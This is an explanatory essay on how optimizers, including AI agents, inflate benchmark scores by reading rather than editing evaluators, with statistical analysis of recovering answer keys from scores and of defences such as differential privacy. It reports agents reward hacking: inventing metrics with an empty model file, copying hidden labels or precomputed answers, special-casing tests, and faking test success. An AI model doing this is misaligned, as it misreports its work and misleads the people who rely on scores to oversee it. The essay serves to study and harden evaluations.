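# Gaming an Evaluator Through Read Access Alone

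## What reading an evaluator means and how it differs from editing one

Researchers and companies mostly measure AI systems by giving them tasks and scoring the results with software. The *evaluator* is everything that turns a submitted result into a score, including the test items, the reference answers (the stored correct outputs), the scoring code, and the harness that runs them. The *optimizer* is whatever searches for a higher score. It may be a person tuning a model, a training process adjusting a model's weights, or an AI agent (a language model that works through a task with tools such as a command line).

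*Reward hacking* is raising a score by means that defeat the purpose of the task. An optimizer can do this by editing the evaluator to report a higher number, or by leaving it unchanged but reading as much of it as possible and shaping the submission to fit. Write protection guards only against editing, so a score from an unmodified evaluator can still be a very poor measure of how well the optimizer did the task.

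### The parts of an evaluator

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) takes its running example from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks in software repositories. The agent must extend the interpreter of a small scripting language so that a slice can take a step, as in Python. Slicing "abcdef" with a step of two should then return every second letter, "ace". The slice expression is a test input, and "ace" is its reference answer. The harness builds the modified interpreter and runs it on the expression, and the scoring code compares the output with "ace". An agent that has seen the tests can hard-code "ace" for that one expression instead of implementing steps.

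Well-built evaluators usually hold a complete worked answer too. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) defines a task as an instruction, a verifier (the test scripts and supporting files that assign the reward) and a reference solution. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends a reference solution for every task, because it proves that the task is solvable and that the graders work. This is good advice, but it means there is normally an answer for an agent with read access to find.

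A simpler example is a labelled test set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, with the two answers equally common. A submission is a program that receives a question and returns yes or no. The labels are the reference answers, and the scoring code counts the matches and divides by 1,000. Guessing scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so a guesser essentially never reaches 60%.

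### Measured score and true performance

The *measured score* is the number that the evaluator reports. *True performance* is the average that the same submission would earn on fresh items of the same kind, correctly scored. The gap between the two matters to anyone relying on the score. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), a paper on overfitting to shared test sets, calls this gap the meta-overfitting error, defined as the difference between a model's average error on the test points and its expected error on the full distribution. Nobody can observe an expectation over all possible items, so in practice it has to be estimated from a *holdout*, which is data kept back from the optimizer.

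Other work uses the word "true" in a narrower sense. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave agents machine-learning projects to improve and compared the metric from the agent's own copy of the evaluation script with a "true" metric from a trusted scoring script. In the protected versions of their set-up, the trusted script was a clean copy from outside the agent's workspace. A difference between the two metrics can expose an altered scorer, but not a model that has memorized leaked test labels, because the clean script runs on the same test items and also gives that model full marks. Atinafu and Cohen therefore used a log of file accesses to catch leakage.

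### Levels of access

Between an optimizer that learns nothing and one that can rewrite the scorer lie several quite different situations.

| Access | On the 1,000 yes/no items | On the slicing task |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | Nothing | Nothing |
| One bit | Whether the submission beat a threshold | Whether every test passed |
| A score | One of 1,001 possible totals | The share of tests passed |
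| Per-item logs | Right or wrong for each item | Pass or fail for each test, perhaps with error messages |
| Test inputs and scoring code | The questions and the counting rule | The expressions and the comparison |
| Reference answers | All 1,000 labels | "ace" and the other expected outputs |
| Permission to write | Control of any of the above | Control of any of the above |

"Read-only" describes all five levels between the top row and the bottom one, but they provide very different amounts of information. The full set of labels is 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, while a single score carries at most log₂(1,001) bits, just under 10. An optimizer with *score-only access*, which sees only the score of each submission, can therefore learn no more than that from each one, though *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) warns that in principle relatively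 few queries allow substantial overfitting.

The table runs from less exposure to more, but more exposure is not always more useful to the optimizer. On a test of 1,000 yes/no items, a per-item log reveals every answer after one submission, because if the optimizer answers "yes" throughout, the items marked wrong are those whose answer is "no". The questions and the counting rule are one level further down the table but contain no labels. On the slicing task, a failed test reveals only that the returned string was wrong, unless the error message also prints the expected string.

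How much an agent gains from reading scoring code without the answers depends on how good the tests are. Houlamy and colleagues built a grading framework, SplitBench, on the premise that the code can be public. It sorts a task's materials into those the agent may see, those present only where the submission runs, and those that never leave the trusted grader, which include the expected answers and unreleased cases. An agent that knows exactly how the comparison works must still produce the right output for an input it has not seen, and if the task is well tested, that amounts to solving it.

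On a badly tested task, a model can game the evaluator just by reading its code, without a reference answer. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, describes a run in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to build and evaluate a machine-learning pipeline. The model read the submission checker and inferred that the checker never loaded the trained model. It then wrote plausible but invented metrics and an empty model file, and the submission passed every automated check.

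Reading the scoring code can also help a model improve a program without gaming the score. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program to raise its score. It separates the problem-level guidance in an evaluator's source (what the task is and how scoring works) from the instance-level information (the fixed test cases). The guidance can lead to better algorithms, while the fixed cases encourage models to fit the program to those cases. In the paper's signal-processing experiment, exposing the source raised the benchmark score by 0.093 on average but raised the score on unfamiliar kinds of signal by only 0.009.

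The timing of access also matters. A submission must receive the test inputs when the harness runs it, whatever the agent was allowed to see beforehand, which is why a lookup table can match each input to a stored answer and return it. In SplitBench, the agent has already stopped by the time its code receives the inputs, and the code has no network access to pass them on.

### Tampering, read-only gaming, adaptive overfitting and contamination

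*Tampering* means changing the evaluator, its data or its output so that it reports a higher score. An agent can do this without changing the tests. Houlamy and colleagues cite an agent that replaced a download utility that the test setup later called. The replacement installed a test runner that reported success regardless of what the agent had done.

*Read-only gaming* means using information read from an evaluator to raise the measured score without the intended ability. The evaluator itself is not changed. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to work out which telecom records referred to the same entity. One agent found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden label files and converted them into the required output format. Its submission passed all ten tests and earned the full reward of 1.00. Another agent earned the same reward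 by building a working pipeline from the visible data. A common variant in programming is *special-casing*, where the code recognizes particular test inputs and returns the expected outputs without doing the general task.

*Adaptive overfitting* does not require file access. The optimizer uses earlier results to choose each submission, and its choices gradually fit the quirks of that particular test set. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses the term more broadly, for any leak of test-set information to the modeler. The narrower sense is worth keeping because a careful and honest team can overfit this way just by keeping whatever scored best.

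*Contamination* means that test items or answers are present in a model's training data. The model read them before the evaluation began, perhaps without anyone intending it. Houlamy and colleagues say their framework cannot protect published benchmark material, because isolation during the run cannot remove what a model has already learned.

These categories sometimes overlap. A lookup table built from per-item logs is adaptive overfitting by its method and read-only gaming by its result, so arguing over what to call it seems unhelpful.

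### CAISI's categories and the older split in alignment research

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, classifies these cases differently. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its builders implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement's validity. They divide cases into *solution contamination*, where a model accesses information that improperly reveals the solution, and *grader gaming*, where it exploits a flaw in automated scoring to score well without fulfilling the spirit of the task.

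Solution contamination nearly always happens through reading. CAISI found models that looked up walkthroughs of security puzzles online, and models that opened a newer version of a software library that already contained the fix for the bug in question. CAISI distinguishes this run-time access from test material in the training data, so its "solution contamination" is not contamination as defined above.

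CAISI's category of grader gaming covers more than reading the evaluator. It includes test-specific logic, which a model can write only if it has read the tests or inferred their contents. It also includes bypassing the tests altogether, though the attempts to edit test files that CAISI found all failed because the scoring system restored the files before grading. The model that disabled an assertion, a built-in check that halts a program when a condition fails, in the code it was supposed to repair is harder to classify. Houlamy and colleagues list a case of this kind under tampering with acceptance checks. But the assertion was part of the submission and the evaluator stayed intact, so it was not tampering under the definitions used here. It was read-only gaming only if the model relied on something it had read in the tests.

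Sources also disagree about whether cheating requires a broken rule. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines it as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that reaches a goal through a shortcut. NIST's *Background*, which accompanies the CAISI findings, defines it by the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. The second approach is more useful for judging a score, because an agent can try forbidden things and fail, which leaves the score sound, and a team can submit to a leaderboard hundreds of times within the rules and end up with an inflated score.

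Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, made a related distinction earlier for reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts and learns from a numerical reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) distinguish exploiting a misspecification in the process that computes reward, which they call *reward gaming*, from modifying that process, which they call *reward tampering*. Where an agent would normally influence reality to match its objective, for instance by guessing the right label, a tampering agent changes the objective to match reality, for instance so that every label counts as correct. It can do so through the reward function, the feedback that trains that function, or the function's input, as when it glues a picture in front of its own camera.

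*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already argued that the two problems may need different remedies, with a more accurate reward model for gaming and stronger software, hardware and feedback channels for tampering. Usage of the two terms was never entirely settled. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues treat reward tampering as one challenge within a wider class, which they illustrate with a student who copies another student's homework.

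The copying student is a reader, and readers don't fit neatly into the older split between gaming an objective and tampering with it. They leave the objective alone, which puts them on the gaming side. But the 1,000 yes/no items offer no misspecification to exploit, because counting correct answers is exactly the right rule. The evaluation fails because the labels were not kept secret, so making the rule more accurate or tamper-proof would not stop someone who has them.

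### An editor and a reader on 1,000 items

Suppose two optimizers have no ability on the yes/no task, and one can edit the evaluator while the other can only read it. The editor changes one line of the scoring code so that every answer counts as correct, and scores 100%. The reader copies the labels into a lookup table with 1,000 entries, guesses on anything not in the table, and also scores 100%. Both have a true accuracy of 50%, so each score is 50 percentage points too high.

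Reading can also make a system worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. A test set with readable labels fails that condition. If a developer replaces an honestly trained classifier with the lookup table, the measured score rises from 80% to 100% while true accuracy falls from 80% to 50%.

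Reading an evaluator can be compared with editing one by the highest score each can reach, the effort each takes, the traces each leaves, and whether the gain holds up on new tests.

The two optimizers have the same maximum score only because the reader had the whole answer key. With less access, the reader's maximum may be lower, while the editor can still record any score.

Editing takes slightly less effort than reading, since the editor makes one change and the reader copies 1,000 entries. But a program can copy 1,000 entries in an instant, so the reader's main work is finding them, which can take very little effort. In another of Thaman's cases, OpenAI's o3 model had to extract matching records from a large log file, which would have taken roughly eight tool calls if done honestly. It found a file of precomputed answers and finished in two calls.

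Editing an evaluator and reading one leave different traces. An edit changes the scoring file and therefore its hash, a short value computed from the file's contents. Reading the file leaves the evaluator unchanged, so the read itself appears only in a record of file accesses, though anyone who inspects the submission's code can still find the lookup table.

Whether a new test exposes the reader, the editor, or both depends on which part of the test is new. If a clean copy of the scoring code grades the same 1,000 items, the editor's score drops to about 50% while the reader's stays at 100%. With clean code and 1,000 new items, both score about 50%. But if the items are new and the altered code is still in place, the editor still scores 100%.

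## Calculating how far scores alone allow overfitting

Every score depends on the answer key, so an optimizer that sees only its scores can still work out part of the key, and eventually all of it, if it collects enough of them. The speed depends mainly on whether it uses earlier scores to choose later submissions. The example here is again the test of 1,000 yes/no items, taken by an optimizer with no ability at the task, whose true accuracy is always 50%.

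### Submissions fixed in advance

Suppose a team writes k submissions before it sees any score. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far the average of many independent quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. For a single submission on n items, the probability that measured and true accuracy differ by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). The *union bound* extends this to all k submissions. The probability that at least one of them is off by more than ε is no larger than the k separate probabilities added together, which is 2k·exp(−2nε²). Setting that equal to a chosen failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

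ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

With n = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the error limit is 4.3 percentage points for one submission, 7.0 for 400, and only 9.4 for a million, because k appears inside a logarithm. The score of one random guess has a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The best of 400 guesses typically scores about 55%, which is about three standard deviations above the average and somewhat short of the limit.

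The derivation requires each submission to be independent of the test items. A submission that depends on earlier scores also depends on the items used to compute them, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on contest leaderboards, therefore treats adaptive submissions as a separate problem.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) restores the union bound by counting the submissions the optimizer could have made. After b bits of feedback, a given strategy can have led to at most 2^b different submissions. In principle one could list them all before drawing the test items, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each, and the union bound holds with 2^b in place of k. The error limit becomes √((b·ln 2 + ln(2/δ))/(2n)). It now grows roughly with √b, much faster than the √(ln k)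 growth of the original bound. After 100 one-bit answers the limit is 19 points, and after 400 it is 37. Full scores carry nearly 10 bits each, and after 72 of them the limit passes 50 points and no longer rules out a perfect score.

### The majority-vote attack

An error limit of 37 points does not mean that anyone can actually gain 37 points. But Blum and Hardt describe an attack that gets about halfway there, and it doesn't involve looking at a single test question. A slightly improved version has three steps:

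1. Submit k lists of random answers and note each score.
2. Invert every list that scored below half, so that each yes becomes a no and each no a yes.
3. For each item, take the majority answer among the k lists, and submit the result.

If yes is +1 and no is −1, the product of answer and label is +1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong. The average of this product over the n items of a random list is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. Inverting the lists that score below 50% replaces the average with its absolute value, whose expected value is √(2/(πn)), or 0.025 for 1,000 items. After step 2, a list of 1,000 answers is therefore right on about 51.3% of the items on average.

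Now consider a single item. It receives k independent votes, each with mean √(2/(πn)) and a standard deviation very close to 1. The sum of the votes has mean k·√(2/(πn)) and standard deviation √k, so the mean lies √(2k/(πn)) standard deviations above zero. The majority is right when the sum is positive. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, the expected measured accuracy is

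Φ( √(2k/(πn)) )

| Submissions on 1,000 items | Limit if fixed in advance (δ = 5%) | Best of k random guesses | Majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 400 | 57% | 55% | 69% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 55% | 79% | 50% |

When k is much smaller than n, the gain is close to √(k/n)/π, so doubling the gain takes four times as many submissions. Blum and Hardt's version drops the low-scoring lists instead of inverting them, which wastes half the votes. After 400 submissions it would reach about 64% instead of 69%.

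The random lists are all fixed in advance, and the Hoeffding limit holds for every one of them. It fails only for the final submission, the only one that depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to cause overfitting.

The attack also uses only one bit of each score, whether the list got more than half the items right. Reporting only whether a submission beat a threshold therefore offers little protection if the threshold is near a typical submission's score. Rounding does not help much either. Blum and Hardt proved that the gain still grows as √(k/n) when the reported scores are off by up to 1/√n, which is 3.2 points on 1,000 items. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, rounded scores to five decimal places, which would be too fine to stop the attack on any test with fewer than ten billion items.

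Blum and Hardt tested the attack on a simulated contest with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the public leaderboard. The attacker did not need to know which 4,000. The score on those labels improved steadily as the attacker submitted more entries, while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed at chance.

An honest analyst can do much the same thing by accident. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) describes an analyst who has n data points with d attributes, all of them pure noise. The analyst checks whether each attribute averages above or below zero, then combines the attributes into one linear model with matching signs. The model's expected score on the data is √(2d/(πn)), the same expression as inside Φ above, although its true score is zero. A team that tries hundreds of small changes to a model and combines the ones that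 raised the test score follows a similar procedure.

Most teams start with a model that is much better than chance, which leaves fewer items to gain on. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* suggests treating n as the number of items that are hard to classify. Suppose a model is right on 700 of the 1,000 items and can only guess on the other 300, so its measured accuracy is 85%. Attacking those 300 items with 100 submissions would get about 68% of them right, raising the overall score to about 90%.

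Extra answer options also slow the attack. The same paper proves that with m equally likely options per item, the number of queries needed for a given gain grows at least in proportion to m. Its experiments used ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 classes. Even using a model already about 75% accurate, the best attack overfitted by only about 3% after 5,000 queries. An attack with no prior knowledge would gain about 10 points from 5,000 queries on 50,000 yes/no items.

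### When scores amount to reading the labels

An optimizer that sees exact scores and controls its answer to each item can establish labels for certain, which the majority vote never does. It first submits yes for every item, then changes the first answer to no. If the score rises by 0.1 points, the first label is no, and if it falls, the label is yes. Repeating this for the other items takes n submissions in all, because the first score gives the total number of yes labels, so the last label can be worked out from the others. After 100 submissions this method reaches only 55%, compared with 60% for the majority vote. The two methods are equal just before 400 submissions, and after 1,000 the item-by-item method has identified every label.

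Changing many answers at once is much faster than changing one at a time. Working out the correct answers from scores is then a version of the *coin-weighing problem*, in which someone must find the counterfeit coins in a pile using a spring scale that shows the total weight of any chosen group. A test score is also a total over many items. Erdős and Rényi showed in 1963 that the best strategy for n coins needs a number of weighings proportional to n/log n.

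For n = 1,000 items, the scores of random answer lists cluster around 500, so each score carries on average about ½·log₂(πen/2) bits, or 6 bits instead of the maximum of 10. For large n, this is roughly ½·log₂ n. The answer key contains n bits, so recovering it takes about 2n/log₂ n submissions, which is 200 for 1,000 items.

Random lists come close to this number. If two possible answer keys differ in 500 places, a random list earns the same score against both with probability about √(2/(500π)), or 3.6%. The chance that all 215 random lists score the same against both is about 1 in 2^1034, and there are only 2^1000 possible keys. Keys that differ in fewer places are harder to tell apart, but there are far fewer of them. The true key is therefore almost certainly the only one that fits all 215 scores. Checking every key is infeasible, but Bshouty published an efficient algorithm in 2009 that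 needs a number of weighings of the same order.

So about 200 exact scores on this test are as good as a copy of the labels, while a majority vote over 200 lists reaches only 64%. The faster methods are more fragile, however, because rounding scores to whole percentages usually hides the effect of changing one answer. Rounding barely affects the majority vote.

Per-item logs make this unnecessary, because one submission reveals every label on a yes/no test. On a multiple-choice test with four options, three submissions are enough (all A, all B and all C), because the answer to any item marked wrong all three times must be D.

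### Whitehill's attacks on log-loss and AUC

Many contests ask for probabilities instead of definite answers, and often score them by *log-loss*, the average, over all items, of the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Lower is better, and a perfect submission scores 0. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) shows that a contestant can choose the probabilities so that every combination of labels on a small batch of items produces a different loss. One score is then enough to identify the combination, just as the total weight on a scale is enough to tell which of four weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grams are on it.

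Whitehill tried this in Intel and MobileODT's 2017 Kaggle contest on cervical-cancer screening. Contestants sorted images into three classes and could make five submissions a day. In the first stage, Kaggle reported the log-loss on all 512 test images. In each submission after the first, Whitehill assigned the specially chosen probabilities to six images, the known answers to images already solved, and one third to each class for the rest. Six images have 3⁶ = 729 possible labelings, and a program checked which of them matched the reported loss. Whitehill could not find suitable probabilities for batches of seven, because the 2,187 possible losses are too close together to tell apart at the available precision.

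After 98 rounds, or about 20 days at the daily limit, Whitehill had all 512 labels and a log-loss of 0.00000. That score tied with several others for 4th place out of 848 on the first-stage leaderboard, and Whitehill reached it without downloading the images or training a model. The labels contain about 811 bits of information, so each score revealed about 8 bits on average.

The second stage used a larger test set, but the public leaderboard still used the original 512 images, so the perfect score stood for about two more weeks. Kaggle then calculated the final ranking on the whole set. Whitehill had given equal probabilities to the three classes on the other 75% of images and fell to 225th.

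Reporting the loss on a hidden subset of the items makes the attack harder but does not prevent it. In a simulation with 2,048 items, of which 512 counted toward the loss, Whitehill's program first estimated the size of the subset, then probed four items at a time to infer which ones counted and what their labels were. It inferred 93.6% of the labels correctly when losses were reported to five decimal places, 59.4% with three places, and 38.8% with one place, which is not far above the 33.3% expected from guessing.

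An earlier paper, *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015), studied contests that report *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a system ranks a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. In an example with four items, only one set of labels fits an AUC of 0.75. A perfect AUC of 1 would have revealed less, because three sets of labels fit it.

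A single AUC can also reveal some labels on a larger test. Suppose a contestant knows that a test has 45 negative and 55 positive items, and scores 0.985 on it. There are 45 × 55 = 2,475 negative-positive pairs, and the score means that about 37 of them are in the wrong order. If one of the 7 lowest-ranked items were positive, it would rank below at least 39 negatives, which is more wrong pairs than the score allows. So the bottom 7 must all be negative, and by the same reasoning the top 17 must all be positive.

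This attack is much weaker than the one on log-loss. It requires a model that is already very good, and Whitehill did not try it in a real contest. A second method, which uses the AUC to refine the probability of every label, produced small gains in a simulation with 16 items, but Whitehill's program for it checks every possible labeling, which is impossible on a large test. Whitehill also proved that the number of labelings that fit any given AUC can grow exponentially with the size of the test. But *How Does Knowledge of the AUC Constrain the Set of Possible Ground-truth* (2017) found that the number can also fall as the test gets larger, up to a point that depends on the test.

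### What differential privacy permits

All these attacks exploit a scoring system that reports the plain result on the test set, sometimes rounded. In a 2014 paper, Dwork and colleagues studied how much better a system could do if it could answer differently. In their model of *adaptive data analysis*, the system holds n items drawn independently from an unknown distribution. An analyst sends it *statistical queries*, each a function that assigns every possible item a number between 0 and 1. The correct answer is the function's average over the whole distribution, not over the n items. For example, an analyst can ask for a classifier's true accuracy with a function that assigns 1 to each item the classifier gets right and 0 to each it gets wrong. The analyst can use all previous answers to choose the next query, and the system succeeds if, with high probability, every answer is within α of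 the correct one.

A system that reports plain averages can handle only about α²n adaptive queries. Adding random noise lets it handle more, provided the noise is large enough to make the answers *differentially private*, meaning that replacing any one of the n test items would barely change the probability of any answer. An optimizer overfits by learning the peculiarities of individual test items, and private answers reveal very little about any one item.

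*Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) names two properties that suit this form of privacy to the purpose. Nothing the analyst does with private answers can make them less private, and a sequence of private answers remains private to a degree that can be calculated, even when each query depends on earlier answers. Older definitions of stability in machine learning lack these properties.

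Dwork and colleagues showed that about √k/α^2.5 items are enough to answer k queries within error α. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) improved this to √k/α², so n items support about α⁴n² queries. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 100,000 items with an allowed error of 5 points support about 250 queries with plain averages, 3,000 with Dwork and colleagues' private method, and 62,500 under the improved analysis.

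The noise helps much less on small tests. Its standard deviation is roughly √k/n, which is 3.2 points for 1,000 submissions on 1,000 items. That much noise would lower the majority vote's result from 79% to about 64%, which is still 14 points too high.

These guarantees hold regardless of the attacker's skill, computing power or knowledge of the subject, as long as the noisy answers are the attacker's only source of information about which items are in the test set. They don't cover an agent that finds the labels in a file.

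### The hardness results near n² queries

Dwork and colleagues also describe a method that can answer a nearly exponential number of queries, but its running time grows with the number of possible data items, which is exponential in the number of attributes. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) showed that answering so many queries requires a long running time, because no efficient system can guarantee accurate answers to more than about n³ adaptive queries. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to about n², or a million queries for 1,000 items. Differential privacy reaches the lower limit at a fixed error, apart from logarithmic factors.

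Both proofs describe an attacker who reconstructs the test set from the answers. The method comes from *fingerprinting codes*, which a film distributor could use to trace pirates. Each customer receives a copy with slightly different watermarks, and even a pirated copy assembled from several customers' copies can be traced to at least one of them. In the proofs, the possible data items correspond to the customers, the items in the test set to the pirates, and the system's answers to the pirated copy. Accurate answers therefore reveal which items are in the test set. Hardt and Ullman's attacker finds the items one at a time, using about n² queries for each, or about n³ in total. Steinke and Ullman's code adapts as it goes and finds them all with about n² queries.

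Once it knows the test items, the attacker can easily write a query for which those items are unrepresentative, such as one that is 1 on them and 0 on all others. But the system could still work out the right answer by evaluating the query on items outside its test set. To prevent this, the attacker encrypts the queries so that the system can read their values only for items in its test set.

The proof for this attacker assumes that secure encryption is possible (technically, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse) and that the system lacks the computing power to break it. It also assumes that each item has enough attributes for the number of possible items to grow faster than any fixed power of n. Steinke and Ullman's second version does not need one-way functions and defeats even a system with unlimited computing power, but it requires each item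 to have on the order of n² attributes.

The oddest assumption is that the attacker chooses the distribution and knows it completely. In *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*, Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023) object that someone with that knowledge would have little reason to send queries. They split the attacker into two parties who cannot communicate, one who chooses the distribution and one who sends the queries. The limit of about n² queries still holds, so it does not depend on the attacker's inside knowledge. But the new proof requires public-key cryptography, which is a stronger assumption than one-way functions, and Nissim and colleagues show that any efficient attack built like the known ones would require it too.

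The hardness results limit what a scoring system can guarantee against every possible attacker, including attackers who send encrypted queries, which no ordinary team does. They also apply only to systems designed to answer every query accurately. Blum and Hardt's Ladder and Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout avoid the limit by guaranteeing less. Ladder reports a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best, and Thresholdout mostly just confirms that a result holds up on the holdout.

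For a leaderboard that reports exact scores, the relevant threshold for the number of submissions is 2n/log₂ n, about 200 on the 1,000-item test, not n². That threshold assumes a deliberate attack. Ordinary competitors seem to overfit far less, since *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting across more than a hundred Kaggle contests.

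## Checking whether the optimizer saw the data or only its scores

Scores can reveal an entire answer key, yet researchers have submitted models to the same few public benchmarks for years with very little sign of overfitting. The best-supported explanation is that ordinary optimizers use scores to choose among standard methods, and that choice reveals little about individual test items. This explanation does not apply to an optimizer that can read the items, so anyone judging a score should find out early whether the optimizer saw the data or only its scores.

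### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's contest format lets researchers measure adaptive overfitting fairly directly. Kaggle usually splits the test items at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for every item without knowing which part it belongs to, and they see only their public scores until the contest ends. Because they can't adapt to private scores they haven't seen, the private part serves as a holdout. The public score minus the private score estimates how much a submission has overfitted.

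*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* applied this method to 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Of these, 34 used plain accuracy as the score. In 33 of the 34, public and private accuracy rose together and stayed nearly equal. The exception was a contest on robot surface detection, whose organizers confirmed that the public and private test data were not comparable random samples.

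The accuracy contest with the most submissions had 35,247 of them, on about 249,000 public items. On a yes/no test of that size, a single attacker with that many submissions could gain about 12 points by majority vote. A speech-recognition contest had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public items. On a yes/no test of that size, about 550 exact scores would reveal every label. Yet among the top 10% of submissions to the speech contest, private accuracy was if anything slightly higher than public accuracy.

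The meta-analysis did find signs of mild overfitting. In a contest on predicting insurance purchases, the public scores of the top 10% were about one point too high. The study also calculated how often a purely random split would produce gaps as large as those observed. Most of the contests it examined in detail had more large gaps than expected by chance, especially among the top submissions. But with 200,000 items, even a tiny systematic difference is statistically significant, and submissions tend to deviate together because many contestants use the same software libraries.

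Five of the 34 contests had average gaps well above two points. One was the robot contest. The other four had very little independent test data. Three of them had a public or private part of about 200 items or fewer, and the fourth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. The study suggests 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of Kaggle's first 15 years, is more pessimistic and warns that contestants can easily overfit a public leaderboard. Its main examples are the contests with the largest average gaps between public and private scores. Because these contests were chosen for their large gaps, they cannot show how common overfitting is. Small test sets and non-random splits also produce large gaps.

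Contestants can overfit on purpose. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with close to 2,000 participants. The team that led the public leaderboard said it had "played" it, adjusting its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team fell to eighth place on the private leaderboard.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

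Most public benchmarks have no private half, so checking them requires new test items. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark with ten classes. They used the original image sources and labeling instructions. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

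At first sight these drops look like the result of a decade of overfitting. But a drop from an old test to a new one has three possible components:

- the *adaptivity gap*, which comes from fitting models to the old test items;
- the *distribution gap*, which arises if the new items are harder or different in kind;
- sampling error, which for 10,000 items is only about one point either way.

Recht and colleagues separated the first two by comparing older models with newer ones. Newer models come from more rounds of tuning on the same test, so if adaptation caused the drop, they should lose more. In fact they lost less. The fitted relationships were

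CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to 1.11 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a method from before deep networks fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. On ImageNet, a similarly old method lost 11.0 points, about the same as the best model's 10.7. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* notes that models older than the ImageNet test set show a comparable drop, although nobody could have fitted them to it.

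The ranking of models hardly changed either. The 2025 position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* still describes the findings on ImageNet and Kaggle as a deep surprise.

The new images were probably harder because of how they were selected. ImageNet's creators showed candidate images to paid annotators and kept those that enough annotators matched to the intended label. The share of annotators who select an image is its *selection frequency*, and images with a high frequency are usually easier for models too. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from one pool of correctly labeled images, changing only how they used selection frequency to choose images. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one set, 3.2 points lower on another, and 2.1 points higher on the set with the most frequently selected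 images.

The 11.8-point drop occurred on the set that Recht and colleagues had matched to the original ImageNet by selection frequency, which should have made the two equally hard. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of this drop to noise in the matching. Recht and colleagues had estimated each image's frequency from about ten annotators, so some estimates were too high and others too low. The candidate pool had not yet been filtered and contained many poor images, so a candidate measured at 70% was more likely to have a true frequency of 60% than 80%. The opposite was true of the original ImageNet images, which had already passed a filter. Matching on measured frequency therefore paired original images with harder candidates.

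Engstrom and colleagues remeasured the frequencies with 40 annotators per image and found averages of 85.2% for the original test set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the drop remained unexplained. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that comparing old and new models would miss overfitting that inflated every model's score equally. But even if overfitting caused the whole remainder, it would amount to less than four points by this estimate, after almost ten years of intensive use.

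### Similar models and many classes

The union bound counts every submitted model as a separate chance of a lucky test score. If two models succeed and fail on the same items, their lucky scores occur together, so the second model adds little risk. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of the items, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Models from an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10 agreed even more, on about 97.5% of items.

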